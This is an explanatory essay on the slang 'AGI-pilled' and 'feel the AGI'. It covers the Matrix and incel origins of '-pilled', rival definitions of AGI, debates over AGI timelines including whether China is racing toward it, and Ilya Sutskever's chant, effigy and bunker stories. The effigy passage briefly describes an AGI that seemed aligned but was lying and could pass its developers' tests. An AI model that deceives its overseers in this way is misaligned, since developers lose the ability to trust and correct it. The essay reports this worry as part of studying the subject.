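# "AGI-pilled" and "feel the AGI": slang for believing that AGI is near

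## Where the ending "-pilled" comes from

In November 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told reporters in San Francisco that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achievable, near and of great consequence. A related phrase, "feel the AGI", is a refrain that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever reportedly led at the company. Nadella qualified his use of the label, according to a report from The Verge carried in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" he was asking how a political economy would organise itself around AGI, but he did not think that today's models were conscious.

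The "AGI" in "AGI-pilled" usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but researchers have no agreed definition of it. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term in a 1997 conference paper that was soon forgotten. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in the early 2000s, when he and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problems, unlike the single-task programs of the time.

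Later definitions of AGI differ, as Kahn (2026) shows in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio used a well-educated adult as the standard and gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57 percent. Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 that a system should at least match the median adult on each of ten faculties, including memory and social cognition. The Information reported in 2024 that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

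Definitions of AGI differ so much that people can disagree about whether it has already arrived. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI", but he was responding to a podcaster's unusual test, which was whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang added that nobody had said the company must stay that valuable. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

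Test scores have not settled the argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that were new in March and very hard for AI at the time. Astra scored 99.9 percent on it when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7 percent in their standard setup. But the puzzles' makers had cautioned that even a full score would not prove AGI. So someone who says that AGI is near, or claims to be AGI-pilled, has not said exactly what is near.

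### The red pill

The ending "-pilled" comes from a scene in *The Matrix*, the 1999 film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. A rebel leader called Morpheus offers two pills to Neo, an office worker who feels that something is wrong with the world. The blue pill will let Neo wake up in his bed and believe whatever he wants, while the red pill will show him the world as it is. He takes the red pill and learns that machines keep humanity enslaved inside a simulation. In an earlier film, *Total Recall* (1990), the hero is also offered a red pill that will supposedly wake him from a dream, though that film presents the offer as a trick.

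Four parts of the scene matter for the slang that grew out of it. The first is a hidden truth, which Morpheus says is all he is offering, according to the transcript on Know Your Meme, a catalogue of internet jokes. The second is a single moment of choice, with one pill in each hand. The third is that the choice can't be undone. Morpheus warns, in lines that StayHipp quotes in its explanation of the term, "After this, there is no turning back." The fourth is a sleeping majority, everyone else in the simulation, who believe it is the real world.

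The story also flatters anyone who sees himself as Neo. As The Ringer's *The Twisted, Stolen Legacy of the 'Matrix' Red Pill* (2021) points out, Neo's dreary life turns out to be the fault of others who rigged it, and the pill starts him on the way from nobody to messiah.

People online first used "red pill" without a particular political meaning. An Urban Dictionary entry from October 2004 defines it as "a free-thinking attitude", and in November 2005 Greg Taylor gave the name to an alternative encyclopedia of strange things. Political uses followed. In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who blogged against democracy, published an essay that offered readers ten "red pills" about democracy. A Reddit forum about men's grievances, r/TheRedPill, opened in 2012 and had around 290,000 subscribers when Reddit restricted it in 2018.

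Members of the Reddit forum adapted the film's plot, in which machines have enslaved humanity. DeCook's *How Deep Does the Rabbit Hole Go?* explains that their red pill awakens men to the supposed fact that women and feminism have enslaved them. The far right cast progressive politics and multiculturalism as the captors instead.

Other colours came out of the same circles. *The Extremist Medicine Cabinet* (2019), by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, lists more than a dozen pills, of which the black and white ones matter here. A commenter on a men's-rights blog used "black pill" in 2011, and the blog made it popular among incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and gather in misogynistic forums. A red-pilled incel thinks he is at a disadvantage in dating but that exercise or plastic surgery might improve his chances,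 while a black-pilled incel thinks nothing can, because of his genes. On the far right, the black pill is also the belief that the system is too far gone to change. Dictionary.com defines *white-pilled* as having adopted the belief that there is hope for one's own future or for changing society.

The black pill and the white pill already stretch the film's idea. Red-pilled and black-pilled incels hold much the same theory of how the world works, but disagree about whether anything can be done about it. Serious believers also didn't usually change their minds all at once. For many people, according to the ADL, the red pill is only the first step of a longer journey. Marwick and Furl, who studied how Americans come to hold far-right beliefs online, say a crucial part is played by a community that keeps producing and repeating disinformation, which sounds much slower than taking a pill.

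### How the ending came loose

"AGI-pilled" also depended on a change in grammar. According to Merriam-Webster's entry for *red-pilled*, speakers turned the noun "red pill" into a verb meaning to make someone aware of a truth, and "red-pilled" came from that verb as its participle. Once there were similar words such as "blue-pilled", "-pilled" looked like an ending that could be added to any word.

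In "red-pilled", the first half of the word names the pill, and the listener has to know already what a red pill reveals. A speaker who wants to be more exact must add the topic afterwards, as JD Vance did in 2024 when he recalled how he "started to get redpilled on the whole vax thing". In "AGI-pilled", the topic replaces the colour at the front of the word.

Linguists call a word part that breaks loose like this a "libfix", a term Arnold Zwicky proposed in January 2010 from "liberated" and "affix". In the definition that Zwicky reprints in *Libfix postings*, a libfix carries meaning the way one half of a compound does, but like a prefix or suffix, it typically cannot stand alone. His examples include -flation and -naut. Another libfix is -gate, which journalists took from Watergate and attach to the names of other scandals. "-pilled" doesn't quite fit the definition, because "pilled" sometimes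 stands alone. People have claimed to be "pilled on" Kansas and on cats sitting in gardens, and by 2022 some were asking others to "pill me on" a subject, meaning to fill them in.

Nancy Friedman, who writes about names and words, applied Zwicky's term to "-pilled" in *So many ways to be -pilled*, a 2023 issue of the newsletter Fritinancy. She defined the ending as "under the influence of". Her examples range from political to whimsical. In one, a New York Times reporter wrote that anyone who has played Monopoly has been "unwittingly George-pilled", because an admirer of the land-tax campaigner Henry George invented the game. In another, a New Yorker who had spent nine years around San Francisco described himself as getting "Baypilled".

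By May 2025 "-pilled" was common enough in news headlines for the linguist Mark Liberman to post a list of examples, titled *Pilled-maxxing*, on the blog Language Log. The headlines described California Democrats as "abundance-pilled" and suggested that Catholics and onlookers might be "pope-pilled" before the conclave, and one included the phrase "The Man Who 'A.G.I.-Pilled' Google". People who talk about AI have also coined terms such as "scale-pilled", for having faith in ever larger models, and "doom-pilled", for expecting catastrophe.

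### A strong sense and a weak one

The ending now has two senses. In the strong sense, an X-pilled person has been converted to a truth about X that most people do not see. In the weak sense, the person has suddenly become very enthusiastic about X. Merriam-Webster covers both senses with the phrase "a sudden fixation or indoctrination".

Kaitlyn Tiffany's 2021 Atlantic article *The Alt-Right Has Lost Control of Redpill* described how the word's meaning had weakened. Her examples were people pilled on red sauce, Hank Williams and a Peloton instructor. She thought irony had worn away the idea of waking up to the truth and left something closer to becoming a superfan. She wrote that the word was "approaching the point where it means almost nothing at all".

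She was right about the direction, but the strong sense has survived. One headline on Liberman's list is about whether "Q-pilled" relatives, meaning followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, are lost for good, which implies a deeper change than a liking for red sauce. Listeners can usually tell which sense is meant from the stem. "AGI" is more ambiguous than most stems, since a person can be converted to a claim about AGI and can also just be very excited about it. That may be why Nadella added "in the sense that".

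The joking uses keep some parts of the film's scene and drop others:

- The hidden truth mostly shrinks to a discovery. A trace of it remains in a Slate article about the "birdpilled", for whom watching birds means tuning in to "a new layer of reality".
- The moment of choice loses the choice and keeps the moment. Tiffany and Merriam-Webster both reach for the word "sudden" or "suddenly", while the Monopoly players never chose anything. Even the moment is optional, if getting Baypilled can take nine years.
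- The lack of a way back survives as exaggeration. Merriam-Webster's invented example is someone who deleted social media, "got book-pilled" and now cannot stop reading.
- The sleeping majority disappears almost completely. A person pilled on a song does not suppose that everyone else is living in an illusion about it.

The ending now means only that someone has been won over to something, and it is used jokingly. In February 2021 the journalist Joe Weisenthal announced that he had become "KN95-pilled", after a type of face mask, and immediately asked whether other people's straps kept breaking.

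Using the slang doesn't imply sympathy with the forums where it developed. A Language Log reader who signed as Joe explained that it is funny to apply the word to something as mundane as sleep or as esoteric as AGI because speakers know that some people use it in earnest about things like misogyny. Public Seminar's *From the Sewer of the Internet, a Slang Surfaces* describes its writer saying "proteinpilled" to a friend who was mixing a protein shake, then wondering why the two of them were talking like incels.

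Many people who use "-pilled" have probably never encountered its source. Adam Aleksic, who studies internet language, told Scientific American that he remembers "pilled" passing from the message board 4chan to Reddit before it reached the mainstream. In *Wordpilled Slangmaxxing*, a chapter of his book *Algospeak* (2025), he reports that 80 percent of an audience at Stanford had come across incel vocabulary, and that four months later everyone in an audience at Oberlin College recognised it. He credits recommendation algorithms with spreading the words as jokes. His own feed, which was heavy on urban design, included a meme about a "walkpilled cardiomaxxer".

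In *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, Klein and Golbeck (2024) analyzed 9.2 million posts from five incel communities to find terms that identify members. Their final list of 64 terms leaves out "redpilled" because too many people outside those communities use it.

It is harder to tell from the word what the speaker thinks of the belief itself. By the 2020s critics of the right had taken up "red-pilled" as a sarcastic insult, while some people on the right still applied it proudly to themselves. An essay in The New Atlantis attributes this ambiguity to the metaphor. The red-pilled claim to have escaped the herd, outsiders think the red-pilled are the deluded ones, and the two pills leave no third position from which to judge. "AGI-pilled" is also used in both ways. Nadella applied it to himself, and other people apply it to colleagues they think have become irrational.

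## What "AGI-pilled" says about a person, a company or a government

Nobody seems to have recorded who coined "AGI-pilled", or when it first appeared on Twitter or on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect AI to transform the world. It was in use by the first half of 2025, when ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published a debate on whether China was racing to build AGI. One section was titled "Are policymakers AGI-pilled?", and a footnote defined the word. The headline "The Man Who 'A.G.I.-Pilled' Google" was circulating by May 2025. The slang is probably older than both, since a headline writer needs readers to have some idea of what a word means.

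According to the footnote, an AGI-pilled person believes that AI able to surpass people in essentially every relevant kind of thinking is possible and likely "within years rather than decades". The footnote also calls such AI highly transformative, and adds that the belief justifies large-scale investment. It gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. That makes four claims, and a person can accept some without the others:

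1. AGI is achievable.
2. It is near.
3. It will transform the economy and politics.
4. People should act on this now.

People can act on the belief that AGI is near without investing in AI. Someone who campaigns to stop AI companies from building AGI may accept all four claims as firmly as someone who works for one of those companies.

Surveys show that some researchers accept one of these claims but reject another. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of specialists in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, 58 percent agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field. But 23 percent thought AI could bring revolutionary change and disagreed that AGI should be an important concern. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions have changed since.

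*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar mixture. Among the AI experts it surveyed, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both statements. Still, answers about AGI timing correlated strongly with answers to other questions, which may be why people find it useful to have one word for these beliefs.

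People use the word more loosely in conversation than ChinaTalk's footnote defines it. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, had started asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". In her jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*, she concluded that the AGI-pilled share a belief that humans will soon build machines more capable than themselves, and that particular milestones matter less to them than "a feeling of existential weight". Her description covers the first two claims and some of the third, but she says little about what anyone should do.

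Sun also shows how much change these speakers have in mind. A friend who was thinking of leaving finance for an AI company asked her whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". By that standard, someone who expects AI to matter as much as the internet did is not AGI-pilled.

### Scale-pilled and doom-pilled

"Scale-pilled" describes a belief about how AGI will come about. Gwern Branwen set out the idea in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The hypothesis is that larger neural networks, trained on more data with more computing power, will keep gaining more general abilities without much new insight from researchers. Branwen wondered whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning progress that levels off or progress that keeps accelerating. A scale-pilled person can argue that AGI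 is near by projecting spending on chips, which is fairly easy to do.

Ilya Sutskever is the clearest example of someone who expects AGI but does not think scale alone will produce it. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from about 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and those from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, since more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. But the data is finite, and he did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

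His main reason was that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Sutskever thought that some principle of learning was missing and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Yet he told Patel that a system might learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, in "5 to 20" years. He also thought very rapid economic growth was possible once such systems spread.

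Sutskever therefore accepts that AGI is achievable and would change a great deal, and he has built a company around that belief. It had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might soon show a product. Whether he thinks AGI is near is less clear, because his estimate ranges from five to twenty years and only the low end fits ChinaTalk's definition.

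He was also forecasting something different from the usual idea of AGI. "A human being is not an AGI", he told Patel, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job instead. He imagined an AI like a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little at first and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between reaching AGI through scaling and reaching it through research. It calls Sutskever extremely optimistic about the research. The distinction affects how much confidence a predicted date for AGI deserves, since nobody can forecast the discovery of a missing idea the way they can forecast a chip order.

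Later events have weakened his point about learning, at least for puzzles. In September 2026 the AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. But Sutskever was talking about learning a profession, which is much harder than learning a small game.

Many experts have shared his doubts about existing methods. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 27 percent agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI. But 58 percent did not dismiss AGI as too far away to worry about, so at least 31 percent neither dismissed it nor agreed that existing methods can produce it. AI safety researchers had more faith in those methods, averaging about 3.6 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers both averaged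 below 2.5.

"Doom-pilled" describes a belief about how AGI will turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, lists reasons "why AGI will kill you". He complains that people bring him different ideas about why AGI would be survivable. He and those people may agree completely that AGI is coming.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, is AGI-pilled but shows no sign of being doom-pilled. In remarks that ChinaTalk quotes, he said that achieving AGI was Alibaba's ultimate goal. He reasoned that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine able to do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. Yudkowsky and Wu would both say that AGI changes everything, but they would want nearly opposite things done about it.

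### Testing the definition

Nadella's statement in November 2026 fits the definition only in part. His doubt that models are conscious is consistent with it, because none of the four claims concerns consciousness. A person can think that a machine will take over most office work and also that it has no inner experience. Sun's history of the term shows that definitions of AGI have moved away from inner experience and towards what a system can do.

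Nadella clearly accepts that AGI could upend the economy and politics. In The Verge's report, which Slashdot quotes at length, he worried that a single AI model might gain a monopoly and do the work of every kind of company. He asked what the role of a firm would be if "human capital collapses into token capital". He thought nobody could win an election in an economy with capital and no labour. But most of these statements were conditional, and he gave no date. He said the most important problem was how to spread the technology broadly through the economy.

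Nadella doesn't seem scale-pilled about what his customers should buy. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, describes an essay in which Nadella urges firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model. But this is advice about costs, and someone who expected ever larger models to lead to AGI could also give it.

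An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described a looser meaning on 13 June 2026, writing that San Franciscans apply "AGI-pilled" to anyone who reasons well about the future. A reply disputed that people use the word this way. If roon is right, the label requires none of the four claims. It would fit a careful forecaster who expected AGI in 2070, but not someone who expected it next year for bad reasons. Few people are likely to use the word that way consistently. More likely, speakers who already believe that AGI is near take agreement as a sign of good reasoning.

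In September 2026, Huang and Brockman said that AGI had arrived, which raises a different problem, because something that has arrived is no longer near. Brockman called the release of Astra the beginning of "the AGI era", according to the AGI Society. He said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and that he thought it was already here. Huang had a commercial interest, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. This interest is a reason to discount Huang's enthusiasm, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

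It was also unclear which system was supposed to be AGI. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra had formalised and checked the proof. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with what several had done. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, and a system should manage at least eight of them.

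Saying that AGI has arrived can be a smaller claim than saying that it is near. Well before these statements, Sun had predicted that some company would declare AGI, that everyone would argue about it on Twitter, and that the outside world would look "basically the same as the day before". Someone who thinks AGI arrived that way believes it is achievable but has largely stopped expecting a sudden transformation. Other people now say that superintelligence is near. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, as AI speeds up research and possibly sets off a runaway loop. By late 2026, then, calling someone AGI-pilled no longer made clear what they expected to happen.

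### Is China AGI-pilled?

A government is harder to classify than a person, because its officials disagree and seldom say when they expect AGI. ChinaTalk staged a debate about whether China's government is AGI-pilled between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. They argue mostly over the same plans, meetings and budgets.

The Believer starts with the 2017 state plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Skeptic replies that Beijing then cared about specialised uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and that its AI "megaproject" spread $300 million over dozens of small projects.

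In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained it in the second sense, as systems that can do more than one task. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. This is probably the Skeptic's best evidence, since a ministry that expected human-level AI within a few years would hardly have planned on such a small scale.

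The success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025 gave the Believer more evidence. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks. But hardware makers had the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi, and the government's work report that year mainly promoted practical uses of AI, including in phones and computers.

Chinese spending also looked modest by American standards. The Bank of China announced about $28 billion a year in support for chips, robotics, new materials and many other fields. Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres, was to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

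The two sides disagree about what these sums mean. The Believer says that American export controls deny China the chips it would need for large clusters. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused sites, so it lacks belief in AGI rather than chips. Spending is weak evidence for or against such belief. A government that expects AGI might be unable to get chips, and one that doesn't might still buy them for its army or factories, as the Skeptic admits when the Believer brings up a $47 billion chip fund. The scattering is stronger evidence, because officials who thought AGI was close would have had a strong reason to pool their chips.

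The Believer also argues that Chinese thinkers who worry about existential risk must believe in transformative AI. They may, but they could still think it is far off. Many of the experts in the 2025 survey thought AGI was too distant to worry about but wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. It also warned that its arguments reflected the situation in early 2025 and might become outdated.

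Other readers of the state plans disagree in a similar way. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, takes the view that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Others think Beijing mainly wants to put existing AI to work throughout the economy. The two views conflict less than they seem to once the four claims are separated, because a government can think AGI is achievable and important but doubt that it is near. Such a government could sensibly spread today's AI through hospitals and factories in the meantime.

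The researcher Zilan Qian makes the problem more manageable by asking which AGI is meant, and who in China. The Politburo's phrase may refer to a versatile chatbot, while Wu had in mind a machine with more than 80 percent of human capabilities. Among the people ChinaTalk quotes, Liang said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI. The investor Allen Zhu called AGI's advocates "delusional", but a year later said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". In early 2025, then, some of China's founders were AGI-pilled, at least one investor was wavering, and the country's leaders gave little sign of being AGI-pilled.

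Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI soon matters because American leaders use the supposed race as a reason to hurry. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI has said that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If Beijing mostly wants AI to be widely adopted, the United States could be taking risks to win a race it is running largely alone, and its haste might draw Beijing in. Slowing down would hurt the United States more if Beijing does want AGI soon.

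Export controls make a large difference if a lack of chips is holding China back. If the obstacle is instead a lack of belief in AGI, the Chinese government could change its mind and put a million scattered chips to a new use fairly quickly. ChinaTalk suggests that one warning sign would be the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their tone in public.

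## "Feel the AGI": Sutskever's chant and its later meanings

Unlike "AGI-pilled", which usually describes a person, "feel the AGI" began as an instruction that Ilya Sutskever gave his colleagues while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Outsiders learned of it from "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison noted at the time, in a post about the article, that it drew on research for a book by Hao. Sutskever sat on the board and had helped to remove Altman, so readers were curious about his character, and some of his colleagues had reason to be angry with him.

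Hao and Warzel spoke to ten current and former employees, whose names they withheld. Three who had worked with Sutskever said that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He constantly repeated "feel the AGI", meaning that the company was close to its goal. He led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, at the California Academy of Sciences, a museum in San Francisco. Staff also made a "Feel the AGI" reaction emoji for Slack.

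The chant may not have been limited to the party. *Are you feeling it?*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, says the chants took place at team meetings. *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video made during the crisis over Altman's firing, says Sutskever asked "do you feel the AGI" in job interviews, and mentions one researcher who ended up at Google DeepMind instead.

The holiday party came a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose success had surprised the company. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, which it did not release until March 2023. Some of the people chanting had probably used this better model, so they had more reason to be excited than outsiders knew.

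On a milder reading, the chant was mostly an in-joke. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute says that people at OpenAI often used the phrase "in some tongue-in-cheek ways". The emoji fits his account, and a chant at a holiday party is weak evidence of what anyone believes. But the three employees described how Sutskever behaved at work as well as at a party. He may have meant the phrase seriously while many of the people repeating it did not.

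### The effigy, the bunker and the "rapture"

Retellings often combine the chant with a separate story, in which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that he burned it at a leadership retreat earlier that year, not at the holiday party. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) summarises what two people familiar with the retreat told The Atlantic. They said Sutskever commissioned the figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue what people want, and burned it to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles.

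Hao's book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, gives a different number of burnings and a different meaning for the effigy. *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (Creative Collaboration, 2025), a repost of a Mashable interview, quotes the book's description of the effigy as "a good, aligned AGI that OpenAI had built". The AGI then turned out to be lying, and Sutskever said that OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. He repeated the ceremony at a later retreat. Deck's review of the book, *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025), also counts two burnings.

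The second description is more interesting because an openly hostile AI would be easy to recognise, while one that only seems good could pass its developers' tests, and they would have to give up what looked like their greatest success. Safety researchers have worried about that case for years.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict about the number of burnings, because The Atlantic's sources may have known of only one, which could have been either of the two in the book. The book's count is probably better, since Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for it. But Hao reported both accounts, so the book isn't independent confirmation.

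Burning a wooden figure would also have seemed less strange to the people at the retreat than it does in print, because it is the climax of Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert that is popular with Bay Area technology workers. Deck says Hao's book captures "start-up culture self-parody", and the ceremony may have been partly that. But when Sutskever explained the figure, he described a danger that he was spending much of his time on.

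Sutskever made the bunker remark in the summer of 2023, according to the excerpt from Hao's book quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. He was explaining a plan to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", when one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its core scientists would need protection, and added that going into the bunker would be optional.

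Later reports overstated the evidence for this exchange. Fortune (2025) attributed the last remark to "people present at the time", and Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, wrote that two others at the meeting had confirmed it. In the excerpt, only one researcher who was present describes the meeting. The two other sources say that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, which supports the claim that he talked about one but doesn't confirm what he said at the meeting.

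The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who thought building AGI would bring about a rapture. "Literally, a rapture," the researcher said. In some Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when believers rise to meet Christ. The word was his colleague's, not Sutskever's, so it is better evidence of how he struck people than of what he expected to happen.

The evidence that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent is firmer. Hao heard it from Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and from another person familiar with Sutskever's thinking. By then Sutskever was spending half his time on AI safety, and people around him found him both more excited and more afraid. Within about a year of the holiday party where he led the chant, he was also losing faith that OpenAI could reach AGI, or bear the responsibility for it under Altman.

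Hao had expected talk of AGI saving or destroying the world to be a sales pitch. She told Mashable that her interviews changed her mind, because some people's voices quivered as they described how AGI could destroy humanity. This counts against the idea that everyone at OpenAI was joking or selling something, though it doesn't show that they were right.

### How other people used the phrase

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Both men left the company in May 2024. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by telling his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with "gravitas" appropriate to their work.

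Leike used the phrase to urge more care, which was quite different from its use as a party chant. His readers already worked for a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI, so he almost certainly knew they had thought about it. By telling them to "learn", he implied that someone could work on AGI every day without feeling that it was real. He gave this advice on the day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team.

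Altman used the phrase to promote GPT-4.5 before OpenAI released it. According to BGR, he complained on 20 January 2025 that "twitter hype is out of control again" and asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. On 17 February he posted that trying GPT-4.5 had been "much more of a 'feel the AGI' moment among high-taste testers" than he had expected. The term "high-taste" could lead people who tried the model and felt nothing to blame their own taste.

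GPT-4.5, the model that had made testers feel the AGI, came out ten days later. Altman said it was the first AI that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI's testers rated it higher for emotional intelligence than earlier models, but Fortune (2025) described the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, liked its taste and writing but advised against using it for code or for problems that needed a reasoning model, which included some of the work people most wanted AGI to do.

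On 14 March 2025, about two weeks after the launch, the New York Times published a column by its technology writer Kevin Roose titled *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I*, which also ran under the headline "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." Roose opened with a series of sentences beginning "I believe". He believed that AI had started to surpass people in fields such as mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis, and that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought arguments over whether it was "real" AGI would mostly not matter.

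Roose's prediction about the claims came true with Brockman's statement in September 2026. But he had predicted an announcement, which a company can make whenever it likes. He was also writing when many insiders were saying much the same thing. CJR (2025) notes that his Times colleague Ezra Klein had just told readers that "person after person" from AI companies and government was warning him that AGI would arrive within two or three years.

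By February 2026 the phrase was familiar enough for The Atlantic to use it in a teasing headline, *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026). The article compared predictions by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI, which he preferred to call "powerful AI", might be running by the end of the year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it could take another decade. Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" already. Wong took the spread as a sign of how "squishy" the idea was, and noted that the three men's forecasts had been fairly similar less than two years earlier. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years.

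By then, people were using the phrase for at least three purposes, and a listener has to judge each differently. Sutskever's chant was a rallying cry, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was true. Leike was urging people to take their work seriously, which might be good advice even if AGI were 20 years away, because habits of caution take time to build. Roose gave similar advice to the public. Altman was reporting a reaction to one model, and such a reaction can easily be mistaken.

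### Feeling and believing

All of them could have said "believe in AGI" instead. The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a way to explain what "feel" adds. Her 2008 paper *Alief and Belief* discusses visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that juts out over the canyon. They believe the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet many tremble. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic response that joins an impression of how things are (a very long drop) to an emotion (fear) and an urge to act (get off).

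Gendler thinks beliefs and aliefs change for different reasons. A person revises a belief by weighing all the evidence, at least when things go well. An alief depends on habit and on whatever is in front of the person, so it can lag behind what they know. Gendler once left her wallet at home before a conference and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she had no wallet, she was searching her bag for it so she could put the money away.

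"Feel the AGI" is a call for people to bring their aliefs into line with their belief that AGI is near. Visitors to the Skywalk feel a danger that they do not believe in. With AGI the mismatch is often reversed, because someone may sincerely expect it within five years while nothing in an ordinary working day makes it seem real.

The employee Leike was addressing is an example of belief without feeling. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in 2024 put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 70 percent and would have bet money on it. She might still have treated a skipped safety test like a skipped test of a photo app, because her sense of urgency came from years of working on ordinary software. *Are you feeling it?* reports that Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has remarked on how easy it is to "feel like this is fine".

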